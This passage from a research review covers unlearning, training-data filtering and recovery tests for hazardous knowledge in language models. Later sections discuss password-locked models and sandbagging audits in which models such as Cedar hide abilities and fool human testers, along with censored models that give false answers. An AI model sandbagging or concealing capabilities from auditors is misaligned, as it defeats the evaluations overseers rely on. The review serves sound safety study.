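3. *Distil.* Train the damaged copy on the suppressed model's outputs until it regains at least 95% of that model's performance on the retain set, or has gone once through the pretraining data.

The damage follows the formula

θ_perturbed = (1 − α) · θ_suppressed + α · β · N.

Here θ are the weights and N are random values like those used to initialize a new network. The number α sets how much to shrink the old weights, and β sets how strong the noise is. For example, with α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 and a random value of 0.2 give 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the copy is a new random network.

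Most of the effect came from α. Shrinking the weights without adding noise also worked, even though shrinking destroys no information and can be reversed by scaling the weights back up. Damaging the weights helps because the distillation that follows has to rebuild the network, and it restores only the behavior in the suppressed model's outputs.

The researchers scored robustness on a scale from 0, for a model that had only been through unlearning, to 1, for the never-trained control. If relearning raised accuracy to 80% in the unlearned model, 50% in the control and 60% in the UNDO model, the UNDO model would score (80 − 60) / (80 − 50), or 0.67. Robustness and the computation required both rose with α, roughly linearly for the language models. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched the control's robustness with 60–80% of the computation needed to retrain from scratch. It also kept its advantage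 after 500 steps of relearning, when other methods designed to resist relearning had lost much of theirs.

The first step needed labelled data equal in size to about 0.01% of the pretraining data. The distillation used far more text, but nobody had to sort it into English and Korean, whereas filtering the training data requires a decision about every document.

A commenter on the post, Fabien, disputed both advantages. He argued that a developer could train a classifier on the same small labelled sample and use it to sort the rest. The researchers replied that unlearning lets a developer respond to harmful behaviour that has already appeared, whereas filtering requires predicting which texts will cause it. Fabien also called the results underwhelming, since reaching even half of the control's robustness took about 30% of the computation needed for retraining. The researchers agreed that this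 is a lot, but suspected that the figure would be lower for a large developer. They had expected distillation to need much less computation than it did, and thought that their original models might have had too little training, which would make retraining seem less demanding relative to distillation.

### Weaker results on hazardous knowledge

The researchers also tested UNDO on the WMDP questions, using Google's Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion parameters and was trained on two trillion tokens. UNDO made the knowledge harder to recover after both MaxEnt and RMU, but it also reduced the model's general ability. Accounting for that loss, UNDO did about as well as competing methods.

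| α | General knowledge (MMLU) after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

At α = 0.6, the setting used to compare methods on language and arithmetic, the model could only guess. The WMDP tests therefore used α = 0.25, which preserves much more of the original weights.

Lee, Foote and colleagues attribute the problem to too little distillation. They used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of Gemma's pretraining data, while the small models at α = 0.6 needed about 35% of their pretraining data for language and 20% for arithmetic. This is plausible, and a company with its own training data could check it, but the paper doesn't show that more distillation would fix the problem.

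### What the small models leave open

The language models were weak as well as small. A loss of 4.94 on English means the model typically gave the right next token a probability below 1%. A capable model has many more skills built on top of one another, so damaging and rebuilding it might be harder.

Korean, the skill to be removed, also made up half of the language model's training data and is written in a different script. But knowledge useful for making a weapon is a tiny part of what a model reads, and it overlaps with ordinary biology. The tree stories are closer to that case because the forbidden and permitted text look alike, and the method failed on them.

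The researchers tested for recovery only with relearning tests, which they describe as the strongest kind in the literature. They didn't try probes or ablation on the distilled models, and they acknowledge that UNDO might be vulnerable to some other test.

Relearning speed can mislead, too. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes an experiment with a classifier that sorts news articles into four topics. Its final layers compute A·(sB)·h, where h is the list of activations, A and B are tables of weights, and s is a scale. Setting A to zero makes the output the same for every article and every value of s, so the output contains no information about the topic, but B still holds what the classifier learned. If a tester retrains A by plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate, the algebra implies that recovery speed is proportional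 to s², so recovery is a hundred times slower at s = 0.1 than at s = 1. A higher learning rate cancels the difference, so slow relearning at one rate isn't evidence of removal. Because UNDO shrinks weights, the search over ten learning rates was a necessary precaution.

### Extensions in 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment of copying a control, but several newer papers are relevant. *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (Luong and Chen, 2026) introduces SHIFT, a method that estimates a control's outputs without training one. SHIFT moves a fine-tuned model's weights part of the way back to their values before fine-tuning, trains briefly on the retain set, and uses the resulting change in outputs to predict the control's outputs. It then distils that prediction into the model. On questions about invented authors, SHIFT came on average 3.7 times closer to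 the control than the next-best method, and it stayed close under relearning.

That seems to conflict with the Korean result, because SHIFT also changes an existing network by training on outputs. The results may differ because the facts about the authors came from fine-tuning. Luong and Chen did not test anything learned in pretraining, and Deeb and Roger had already found that most methods remove fine-tuned facts more easily than facts learned in pretraining.

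UNDO damages the whole network equally, and Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Distance Is Not Enough* that this is wasteful. They compared two predictors of resistance to relearning: the distance between the original and unlearned weights, and whether the changes fell on weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. Across 30 models, the rank correlation with the amount of knowledge recovered was −0.36 for distance and −0.78 for the second measure, where −1 would be a perfect prediction.

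They then zeroed the weights that mattered mainly for the forget set. On WMDP's computer security questions, this lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 58.3% to 42.9%, and further training on the retain set did not raise it. After RMU, the same training raised the score from 47.9% to 55.2%. Since this kind of edit needs no distillation, the result is some evidence against Bruce Lee's pessimism about methods that need little compute. But the general knowledge score fell from 78.8% to 66.8%, and on this benchmark the researchers didn't try retraining the model on the hazardous material itself.

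A developer can make a skill harder to learn than it is for the control, a model that never encountered it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical text from the pretraining data and also interrupted pretraining with steps of gradient ascent on medical text, much as Fabien had proposed in the 2025 discussion. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text to reach an unfiltered model's loss on medical papers as a model trained with filtering alone.

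## Filtering dangerous material out of the training data

The unlearning methods described so far start from a network that has already learned something unwanted. *Data filtering* removes the unwanted material from the training text before the network is trained on it. A perfect filter would produce the never-trained control, so no recovery test could bring anything back. Real filters miss some of the unwanted documents and discard many harmless ones, so a filtered model may still learn part of the subject and may also fail to learn some harmless material.

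The most detailed public experiment comes from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and the others on filtered text. The filters were meant to remove the hazardous biology that the WMDP questions cover.

### A word list and a classifier

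Each model trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were general web text, and the last 50 billion came from a mix with more instructional and specialist material.

The filter has two stages. A program first searches every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from the 24,453 biology documents in the WMDP forget set. The list has about 6,000 terms, according to EleutherAI's blog post *Deep Ignorance*, which has the same title as the paper. A document with fewer than two of these terms goes straight into the training data, as about 92% of the web documents did. The rest go to a small classifier, which was trained on some 198,000 labelled documents to tell hazardous biology from ordinary text. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

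The strong filter skips the classifier and drops every document with two or more listed terms, which removed 8.42% of documents from the web text and 9.36% from the final mix. A weaker version used the classifier on the final mix and removed 4.96% of it. Most of what the blocklist removes is probably harmless. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filter catches 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous.

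Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, and the unfiltered model scored only about 50%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore kept 868 questions that other models could not guess from the answer options alone. They also built a test of 1,076 questions in which the model is never shown the options together, and they compared the probabilities it assigned to each answer.

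On this second test, the filtered models scored no better than chance, and they also scored lower than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers saw no loss in common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology. However, these models performed well below other open models of their size, and filtering might cause a larger loss in a stronger model.

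### Circuit breaking as the comparison

The filtered models were compared with models treated by *circuit breaking*, which is applied after training and had resisted tampering best in an earlier comparison of methods. Like RMU, circuit breaking acts on activations and has two training goals. It keeps activations on harmless text close to their original values and turns activations on hazardous text at right angles to their original direction.

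In an invented example with two numbers per activation, a hazardous text originally produces (3, 4), and the treated model might produce (−4, 3) instead. Their inner product is 3 × (−4) + 4 × 3 = 0, so the new activation contains none of the original pattern for later layers to use. Circuit breaking allows any direction unrelated to the original one, whereas RMU has a fixed target.

The training adds small tables of new weights, called adapters, at several layers and leaves the original weights unchanged, which by itself suggests that the knowledge is suppressed rather than removed. A second version also disturbed the model's activations during training to bring out the hazardous behaviour, so that the model would learn to withstand such disturbances.

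Before anyone tried to recover the knowledge, circuit breaking looked at least as good as filtering. It did somewhat better on the multiple-choice questions and somewhat worse when the model could not see the options, and it did little damage to general ability.

### Retraining on hazardous and on harmless text

O'Brien and colleagues retrained each model on the WMDP forget set for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. Earlier defences added after training had failed within several hundred steps at most. The filtered models resisted the retraining for all 10,000 steps, and the researchers reported more than a tenfold improvement over circuit breaking.

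The filter probably had some advantage in this test because its blocklist came from the same documents that the testers later used for retraining. A real developer cannot know which documents an attacker will collect.

The researchers ran a more telling test by repeating the retraining with harmless Wikipedia articles instead of hazardous biology. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change. The circuit-broken model must therefore have had the answers all along, while the filtered models had little or no hidden knowledge to uncover.

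This breaks with the pattern of the earlier cases, but it doesn't make a filtered model safe to publish. Each retraining run took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be the bottleneck, since building the WMDP datasets and tests reportedly cost more than $200,000. They don't know how much effort an attacker would need to assemble an actually dangerous dataset.

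They also tried to strengthen the protection by mixing false biology documents into the last phase of training. This mostly failed, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the documents made the model focus more on biology and helped it exploit weaknesses in the questions.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model that never learned a fact can still use it when the prompt contains it. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Anyone with the abstract could answer them easily, though they were hard for non-experts without it. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Circuit-broken models often failed even then, because circuit breaking disrupts their processing of the whole topic.

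In this test, the method that removed less blocked more. The filtered models did not fail by the definition of removal used here, since any control model that can read would do the same without ever being trained on the material. But the result shows a limit on what removal can achieve when a model has access to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for the text could also read it without the model, which reduces the added danger. A model may still help by explaining or combining what it finds, and questions with the answer in the abstract do not test that.

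Models with both circuit breaking and filtering resisted prompts full of worked examples and disturbances to their activations better than models with filtering alone. But no combination held up when models were retrained on the hazardous text and then asked questions with the abstract supplied.

One result is a reason for caution about recovery tests in general. The researchers searched for a change to a model's activations that made it answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied that change on other questions. The filtered models' multiple-choice scores rose by a surprisingly large amount, but the change did little when the models couldn't see the answer options. The researchers suspect that it brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions, in which case the higher scores reflect those tricks rather than recovered knowledge of biology.

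### What developers disclose about their filters

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025), Anthropic compared pairs of its own models, one trained on all the data and the other without documents that a classifier had flagged as relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed a third of the accuracy above chance. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly.

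That is a modest effect on a model that had little knowledge to begin with. The post also shows how hard it is to choose a filter in advance. A prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate classifier on artificial test documents, but it was too expensive to run on the whole training set. When the researchers used it to recheck documents that a cheaper classifier had flagged, the resulting model scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than one trained without a filter. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones. They left testing whether retraining would restore the lost accuracy to future work.

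Other developers disclose less about their filtering. According to the model card quoted in Fortune (2025), OpenAI filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the training data for its open-weight model. OpenAI also retrained this model itself to estimate the worst that an attacker could do. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the large companies could easily afford such filtering but are "incredibly secretive" about their training data. O'Brien and colleagues list several developers that mention filtering and note that none gives precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result.

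Developers also filter training data for reasons other than removing dangerous knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and postpones filters designed for individual harms until future training runs.

Evo 2, which models DNA, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and ESM3-open was trained without many viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that although further training on the excluded genomes improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities (those with both beneficial and harmful uses), nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have done. It is therefore unclear how much of the lost ability came back.

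### Filtering words instead of documents

A filter that removes whole documents must either discard a long, otherwise harmless article because of one hazardous paragraph or keep the paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving biology. In one version, the model still reads the medical tokens but is not trained to predict them. The other version removes more, replacing the tokens with a blank marker.

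The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. After document filtering, the largest model predicted medical text as badly as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computation. Replacing medical tokens lowered that fraction to less than a seven-thousandth. The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

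A linear probe could tell medical tokens from other tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered ones, even though the filtered models were much worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. A probe's ability to recognise a topic in a supposedly unlearned model is therefore no evidence that the model knows anything about it.

Recognising a topic helps a model learn to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained the models to decline medical questions and answer others. The model with medical tokens replaced declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, and did not refuse ordinary requests notably more often. The model trained on filtered documents declined ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones.

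### Weights set aside for deletion

Every filter depends on labels, and labeling errors in either direction do harm. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a method that depends less on labels. It controls which part of a network learns from which data. During training, an algorithm computes a *gradient* for each weight and uses it to change the weight in a way that reduces the error. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes, depending on the training example, so that training on a chosen subject affects only a chosen part of the network. Developers can then delete that part.

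Shilov and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, developed a version called *selective gradient masking*. It reserves a few units in every layer and divides the training texts into three groups.

- For text that clearly concerns the unwanted subject, only the reserved weights change.
- For text that clearly does not, the reserved weights are switched off, and the rest of the network learns to work without them.
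- For everything else, the whole network trains normally.

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. They tested this on a 254-million-parameter model trained on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. They then retrained each model on a mix of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything.

| Treatment | Biology text needed to catch up |
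|---|---|
| RMU, after ordinary training | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7% of the original text, or about 137 million tokens. So the last two models needed about two thirds as much biology as the unfiltered model was trained on, which is close to learning the subject from scratch. The method slowed general learning by 5 to 6%, and it preserved more medicine and chemistry than the broader filter did.

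The main advantage of gradient masking is that it tolerates missing labels. A smaller experiment tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with some of the Spanish deliberately left unlabelled. An ordinary filter would let all the unlabelled Spanish through to the model. With gradient masking, the network that remained after the reserved weights were removed had learned only as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary network would have learned from 965,000. This is because labelled examples train the reserved weights to handle Spanish, and unlabelled Spanish then mostly changes those same weights. The leak into the rest of the network also shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though these are all tiny models.

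*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, gives each subject its own removable module. An 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module matched the effect of filtering that subject out, and the deleted knowledge was about as hard to restore as filtered knowledge when retraining used roughly half a million tokens. The researchers chose that amount to represent a limited attacker, and they expect more retraining to restore some of the knowledge, even in filtered models.

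### How much resistance filtering really gives

Roland and colleagues trained models of up to 5 billion parameters and found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed subjects widened with size. The 2026 language-model experiments described here all used models smaller than the 6.9-billion-parameter models of 2025, so the original result has not yet been replicated at its own scale or above.

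Results from the smaller studies differ on how durable filtering is. Rathi and Radford's largest document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much medical text to catch up as a model treated with RMU, although the model with medical tokens replaced needed 13 times as much. In Glarou and Jaggi's tests, a filtered model with about a billion parameters needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to match the unfiltered model, roughly a thousandth of the amount Shilov and colleagues measured for biology in a model a quarter of the size.

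Much of the difference probably arises because both experiments measured how well a model predicted text, not whether it could answer questions. Glarou and Jaggi trained their models on educational web pages and then retrained them on research papers, whose distinct style a model can learn quickly. Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia throughout, so their retrained models had no new style to learn. Neither figure is directly comparable to the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, which tested models with questions. Saying that a model "resists retraining" therefore means little without specifying the measure and the amount of text.

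### Missed documents and lost uses

Filtering takes little compute, but a serious comparison of filters requires a full training run for each. The accuracy of the labels remains the weakest point. Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's decisions and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by removing text more aggressively and training a larger model, but this weakened other abilities somewhat. They also worry that the trend with model size could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through. GPT-2 similarly picked up some basic French from stray French phrases in English documents.

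It is harder to preserve legitimate uses with a filter alone, because vaccine researchers need much of the same virology as someone building a weapon. A company that hosts its own models could serve a filtered version to the public and a fuller one to trusted users. GRAM would make this cheaper, because one training run produces every combination of modules, at a fifth of the cost of training five filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting a filtered model consult a database of hazardous knowledge only when it is working for a trusted user. This makes use of a weakness of filtering, which is that a filtered model can still use hazardous information it is given.

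O'Brien and colleagues found that models another team had trained on text filtered for toxicity did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered models. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents but fails for general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can show without special knowledge.

Skills may fall somewhere in between. Roland and colleagues withheld every children's story about deadlines from one small model, and it still predicted such stories as well as the unfiltered model had after 65% of its training, because other stories had taught it most of what it needed. In their cybersecurity test, they withheld research papers on the subject and measured how well the model predicted such papers, but kept ordinary code in the training data. A model that learns to program well from that code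 may also learn to find security flaws, and a test on research papers would not detect that.

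## Models with a capability hidden on purpose

When a recovery test finds nothing, either the model lacks the knowledge or the test was too weak to find it. It is hard to tell which, because nobody knows exactly what an ordinary model contains. Some researchers therefore train a model to hide an ability they know it has, then check whether a recovery test can find it. They can also run the test on models without the ability to check for false alarms.

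### Two levels of skill and a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues made models that do a task well only if the prompt contains a secret password. They trained a strong model to give good answers when a problem came with the password, and to imitate a much weaker model's answers when the password was wrong or missing.

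For programming, the strong model had seven billion parameters and the weak one had one billion. Without the password, the locked model wrote code about as badly as the weak one. Its score with the password showed what it could do, and so the level a complete recovery should reach.

The researchers then tried to restore the ability without the password, by training the locked model on correct solutions from other sources, such as GPT-4. In programming, mathematics and explaining errors in code, one solution was often enough to restore most of the ability, and 512 solutions did little better than four. Restoring it on multiple-choice questions from MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer is only a letter and is easy to memorise.

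Recovery also spread to material that the solutions did not cover. Training on 512 examples from one branch of mathematics unlocked the other branches, and a model locked on both mathematics and programming recovered both after training on one. This worked even when each subject had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with. On MMLU, the extent of recovery beyond the training material varied by subject.

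Poor examples were much less effective. Solutions from an older model, Llama-7B, raised the locked model above Llama-7B's own level, but often left it far below the level it reached with the password, even when there were many solutions. The researchers note that this weakens the conclusions of some real evaluations, such as Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

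The researchers also tried training without any demonstrations. In each of 50 rounds, the locked model wrote solutions, a program picked out the correct ones, and the model trained on those. This recovered most of its programming ability. It worked less well in mathematics, because the one-billion-parameter model it imitated was so poor at the subject that the locked model rarely wrote a correct solution. A tester could face the same problem with a dangerous skill if no human can demonstrate it well and the model almost never shows it unprompted.

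### A blind test of the testers

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which models they had locked. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether people without that knowledge could detect sandbagging, which means concealing an ability during an evaluation. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and another team tried to work out which. The second team spent 160 person-hours on prompts, transcripts and probes, and classified one of the five models correctly. It then had 80 more hours in which it could also train the models, and classified two correctly.

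One sandbagging model, called Cedar, had learned to match the probabilities of a model with eight billion parameters, although it had 70 billion itself. The testers found nothing suspicious in its answers, and after the first stage they considered it the only one of the five fit to deploy. They also put a 95% probability on sandbagging by a model called Yew. Yew was a copy of the eight-billion-parameter model, padded with layers that do nothing to make it look bigger, so it had no hidden ability at all. (The rules rewarded extreme estimates, so 95% probably overstates the testers' confidence.)

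Probes trained to detect deception pointed to Cedar, but they also reacted to double negatives, a habit the first team had deliberately trained into one of the honest models. So the testers did not rely on the probes.

Training on a single correct solution restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. The second model, Oak, underperformed only on hacking puzzles. The testers ran out of time to train it, so the researchers did so after the game. They knew what Oak was hiding, so they could also see that training raised its score by more than the hidden amount. Oak's score on the puzzles rose by about 35 percentage points after training, but by only 13 when they supplied the password. One honest model gained 10 points on science questions after training. In noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win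 by copying the demonstrated moves. The gain in score after training therefore comes partly from new learning, as in the Harry Potter experiment.

Training Oak on other tasks, where it was not sandbagging, barely improved its hacking score. Cedar, which underperformed on nearly everything, improved on many tasks after training on one. Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models, like Cedar, performed badly on the tasks used for training. A tester who doesn't know which skill a model is hiding may train it on the wrong one.

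Taylor and colleagues also had to exclude models that might have truly lost an ability. They allowed no honest model to score more than five points below the model it was made from, because they had no reliable way to verify that a lower-scoring model had lost the ability. The game therefore measures how well testers distinguish a hidden ability from a weakness the model always had, but not how well they distinguish a hidden ability from a removed one.

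### Detecting concealment in unrelated stories

An auditor may not know what subject to ask about. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) tested whether concealment leaves traces in text about something else. They made models conceal one of five subjects, such as athletes or wars, unless the user gave a password. They trained some of these *concealers* further, using gradient ascent, "I don't know" replies or DPO. These are unlearning methods, but the training also included examples in which the password precedes the question and the model still answers it. They gave the other concealers only an instruction in the prompt and left the weights unchanged.

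They then had the concealers and the original models write short stories, and trained a small model, Llama 3 with one billion parameters, to tell the two groups apart. In the realistic test, the detector's training data included no stories from the audited model or from any model concealing the same subject. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| | Concealment by training | Concealment by prompt |
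|---|---|---|
| Detector, models of 7 to 12 billion parameters | 98% | 63% |
| Ten computer science students, 8-billion-parameter model | 70% | 64% |
| Detector, Llama 3 70B and GPT models | Not tested | No better than guessing |

Training damaged the models' writing, which made them easy to detect. Their stories were less fluent and more repetitive, averaging 228 different three-word sequences, compared with 314 for models prompted to hide the capability. The students' individual judgments agreed so little that their averages are less reliable than they look in the table.

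Detection fell to chance with Llama 3 70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5, even though the researchers made the test easier by training the detector on stories from the same model it had to judge. The detector gave every story the same label, and a larger detector did no better. In a separate series of Qwen3 models, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, prompt-based concealment was harder to detect in larger models, while training-based concealment was easy to detect at every size. Ashok and colleagues do not explain the effect of size, but a plausible reason is that a larger model can follow an instruction about athletes without letting it affect a story about something else.

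Hiding a capability with a prompt does little to stop someone who can run the weights, because they can leave the instruction out. It is a real problem for an auditor who can use the model only through its developer's interface.

The detector also can't tell suppression from removal. Every concealer in the study still had the knowledge, so the detector was never tested on a model that had lost it. Training a model to forget might damage its stories in the same way, and the detector would then flag that model too.

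### Checking the scores that unlearning studies report

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, checked measures of unlearning on models with known content. They made 60 versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model by fine-tuning it on facts about invented authors. Thirty versions learned the target facts, which covered a tenth of the invented authors, and thirty did not. They varied the wording of the facts, the learning rate and the length of training so that the comparison would not depend on one training recipe. Some versions in the second group learned wrong answers or biographies of celebrities instead.

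They rated 12 measures for *faithfulness*, the probability that a measure gives a higher score to a randomly chosen model with the facts than to one without them. A perfect measure would have a faithfulness of 1, and one no better than chance would have 0.5.

*Robustness* combines two tests on models that had gone through one of eight unlearning methods. The researchers started with about 400 such models and kept those that the measure counted as having forgotten and that had lost at most 20% of their general usefulness. They first trained them on the target facts again. If a never-trained control gained 0.2 on the measure and an unlearned model gained 0.5, the measure got 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, because it had missed the unlearned model's head start. They then rounded the weights to four bits. If this raised a model's score from 0.2 to 0.4, the measure got 0.5, since rounding cannot add facts.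 (The printed formula for rounding has the two scores the other way round, which would reward this failure, so it is probably a slip.)

The table shows six of the 12 measures. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the other two, so it stays low if either of them is low.

| Measure | What it captures | Faithfulness | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction Strength | How little of the true answer the model needs before it completes the rest exactly | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
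| Exact Memorization | Share of the answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Truth Ratio | Probability of the right answer relative to a similar wrong one | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Paraphrased Probability | Probability of a reworded right answer | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Membership inference (loss) | Whether the model predicts the target text better than similar text it never saw | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
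| ROUGE | Overlap in wording between the model's answer and the true one | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

Extraction Strength did best overall, and Truth Ratio was the most faithful. If the true answer has 20 tokens and the model needs the first five to complete the rest exactly, its Extraction Strength is 1 − 5/20, or 0.75. Extraction Strength may be more robust than checking the model's own reply because the model gets several chances to pick up the answer partway through.

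The faithfulness scores are weaker evidence about hidden knowledge than they seem, because the 30 models with the target facts had learned them in the ordinary way and nobody had trained them to hide anything. A measure can therefore score 0.95 by separating models that readily give the answer from models that never learned it. The robustness tests do include models that may contain hidden facts, but the researchers did not know how much of that knowledge each model still had. Dorna and colleagues had also fine-tuned the facts into the models, and Deeb and Roger found such facts easier to remove than those learned in pretraining.

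The study also compared eight unlearning methods, and their ranking depended heavily on whether it included a comparison with a control model that had never seen the facts. On a scale of forgetting from 0 to 1, gradient difference scored 0.97, while the control scored only 0.31. Gradient difference ranked first on forgetting and general usefulness alone, but last when the ranking also included how closely each model matched the control in membership inference tests.

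### Does planted concealment resemble the accidental kind?

Unlearning and refusal training may unintentionally leave a model with abilities that it doesn't show. There is good evidence that the result is similar to hiding a capability on purpose. Ashok and colleagues used ordinary unlearning methods to train their concealing models, and Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning often adds a thin wrapper over an intact ability. Recovery also looks similar, since a handful of examples restored most of the biology score after RMU and a handful of solutions unlocked the password-locked models. Taylor and colleagues list shallow unlearning among the ways a developer could produce sandbagging by mistake.

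The most important difference from unlearning is the password. Half of the locking process trains the model to use the hidden skill when the password is given, which keeps the skill accessible. Unlearning includes no such training, and gradient ascent works against the knowledge. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a password-locked skill may therefore be easier to recover than one hidden in other ways, and that the condition that triggers it is unusually simple.

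They also tested whether locks are weaker because fine-tuning adds them late. They trained small models of 18 million parameters to apply sequences of simple functions to four numbers, with half of the 32 functions locked. All the models could be unlocked, but those trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as much data as those that acquired it through fine-tuning. This difference matters less for unlearning and refusal training, which also come after pretraining.

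Training a model to stop refusing may not restore abilities it was trained to hide. Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbagging models to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, but the hidden abilities did not return, probably because the models had learned to give weak answers rather than decline. Earlier studies recovered password-locked abilities with this kind of training, but often used examples closer to the hidden task.

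Because of these differences, a test's success at finding a planted ability is weaker evidence about the test than a failure. If prompting can't find an ability that researchers know is there, as with Cedar, then its failure to find one in an unlearned model is little evidence that the ability is gone. A test that does unlock a planted ability may have passed only an easy case.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies open models that Chinese developers trained to censor politically sensitive topics. Qwen3 models often give false answers about the Tiananmen protests or Falun Gong but sometimes answer correctly, so they have at least some of the knowledge. Three of the most reliable ways to get more truthful answers were fine-tuning on general examples of honesty, showing the model a few example answers, and letting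 it write outside its usual chat format. The strongest techniques also worked on larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. These results are evidence that further training can uncover hidden knowledge even when researchers did not plant the concealment. But these models have no password to unlock the hidden knowledge, so there is no score for how much they know in full.

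## Why tests of a model's outputs count hiding as success

Researchers who plant a hidden ability know what a good test should find, but developers who have unlearned something usually have only the treated model's average score on a list of questions. That score estimates how the model answers questions of that kind with its present weights. A claim of removal is much broader, because it means that the treated model does no better than a control model never trained on the material, however the questions are asked and after any small change made to the weights of both models.

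Suppose a model can answer 75% of the four-option questions on a hazardous subject, and its developer trains it to pick a letter at random whenever that subject comes up. On 1,000 questions it will get about 250 right, with a standard error of 14. A model that knows nothing about the subject will also get about 250 if the options contain no clues. Using 100,000 questions reduces the standard error to about 0.14 percentage points but doesn't help distinguish the models, because their expected scores are the same. If a few steps of harmless training then stop the first model from guessing, its accuracy returns to 75%. The original test accurately measured what the model did with its weights at the time, but not what it could do after further training.

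A test that finds no leaks can still miss rare ones. If none of 1,000 prompts brings out the answer, the tester can rule out only leak rates above about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a million user prompts would produce 3,000 leaks, assuming users ask the kind of question that was in the test. Even a near-perfect match with a control's outputs doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. The network that copied a control's outputs on Korean text still had a large head start in relearning the language.

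### Hiding is usually the smaller change

Training changes weights in small steps and stops when the loss is low. Many different sets of weights give a low score on the forget set, and training tends to find one close to its starting point. The retain set strengthens this tendency by penalising damage to everything else. Blocking an answer may require changing a few neurons, while removing the knowledge behind it means changing weights that other abilities also use. A loss computed from outputs is equally low in both cases, so training usually ends with the answer blocked, which is the smaller change. Jain and colleagues found exceptions to this tendency.

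The probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1, so lowering one raises others. Suppose a model gives a memorised sentence a probability of 0.90, a rewording of it 0.06 and all unrelated replies 0.04. If training cuts the memorised sentence's probability to almost zero and the others grow in proportion, the rewording rises to about 0.60. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this the squeezing effect in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*.

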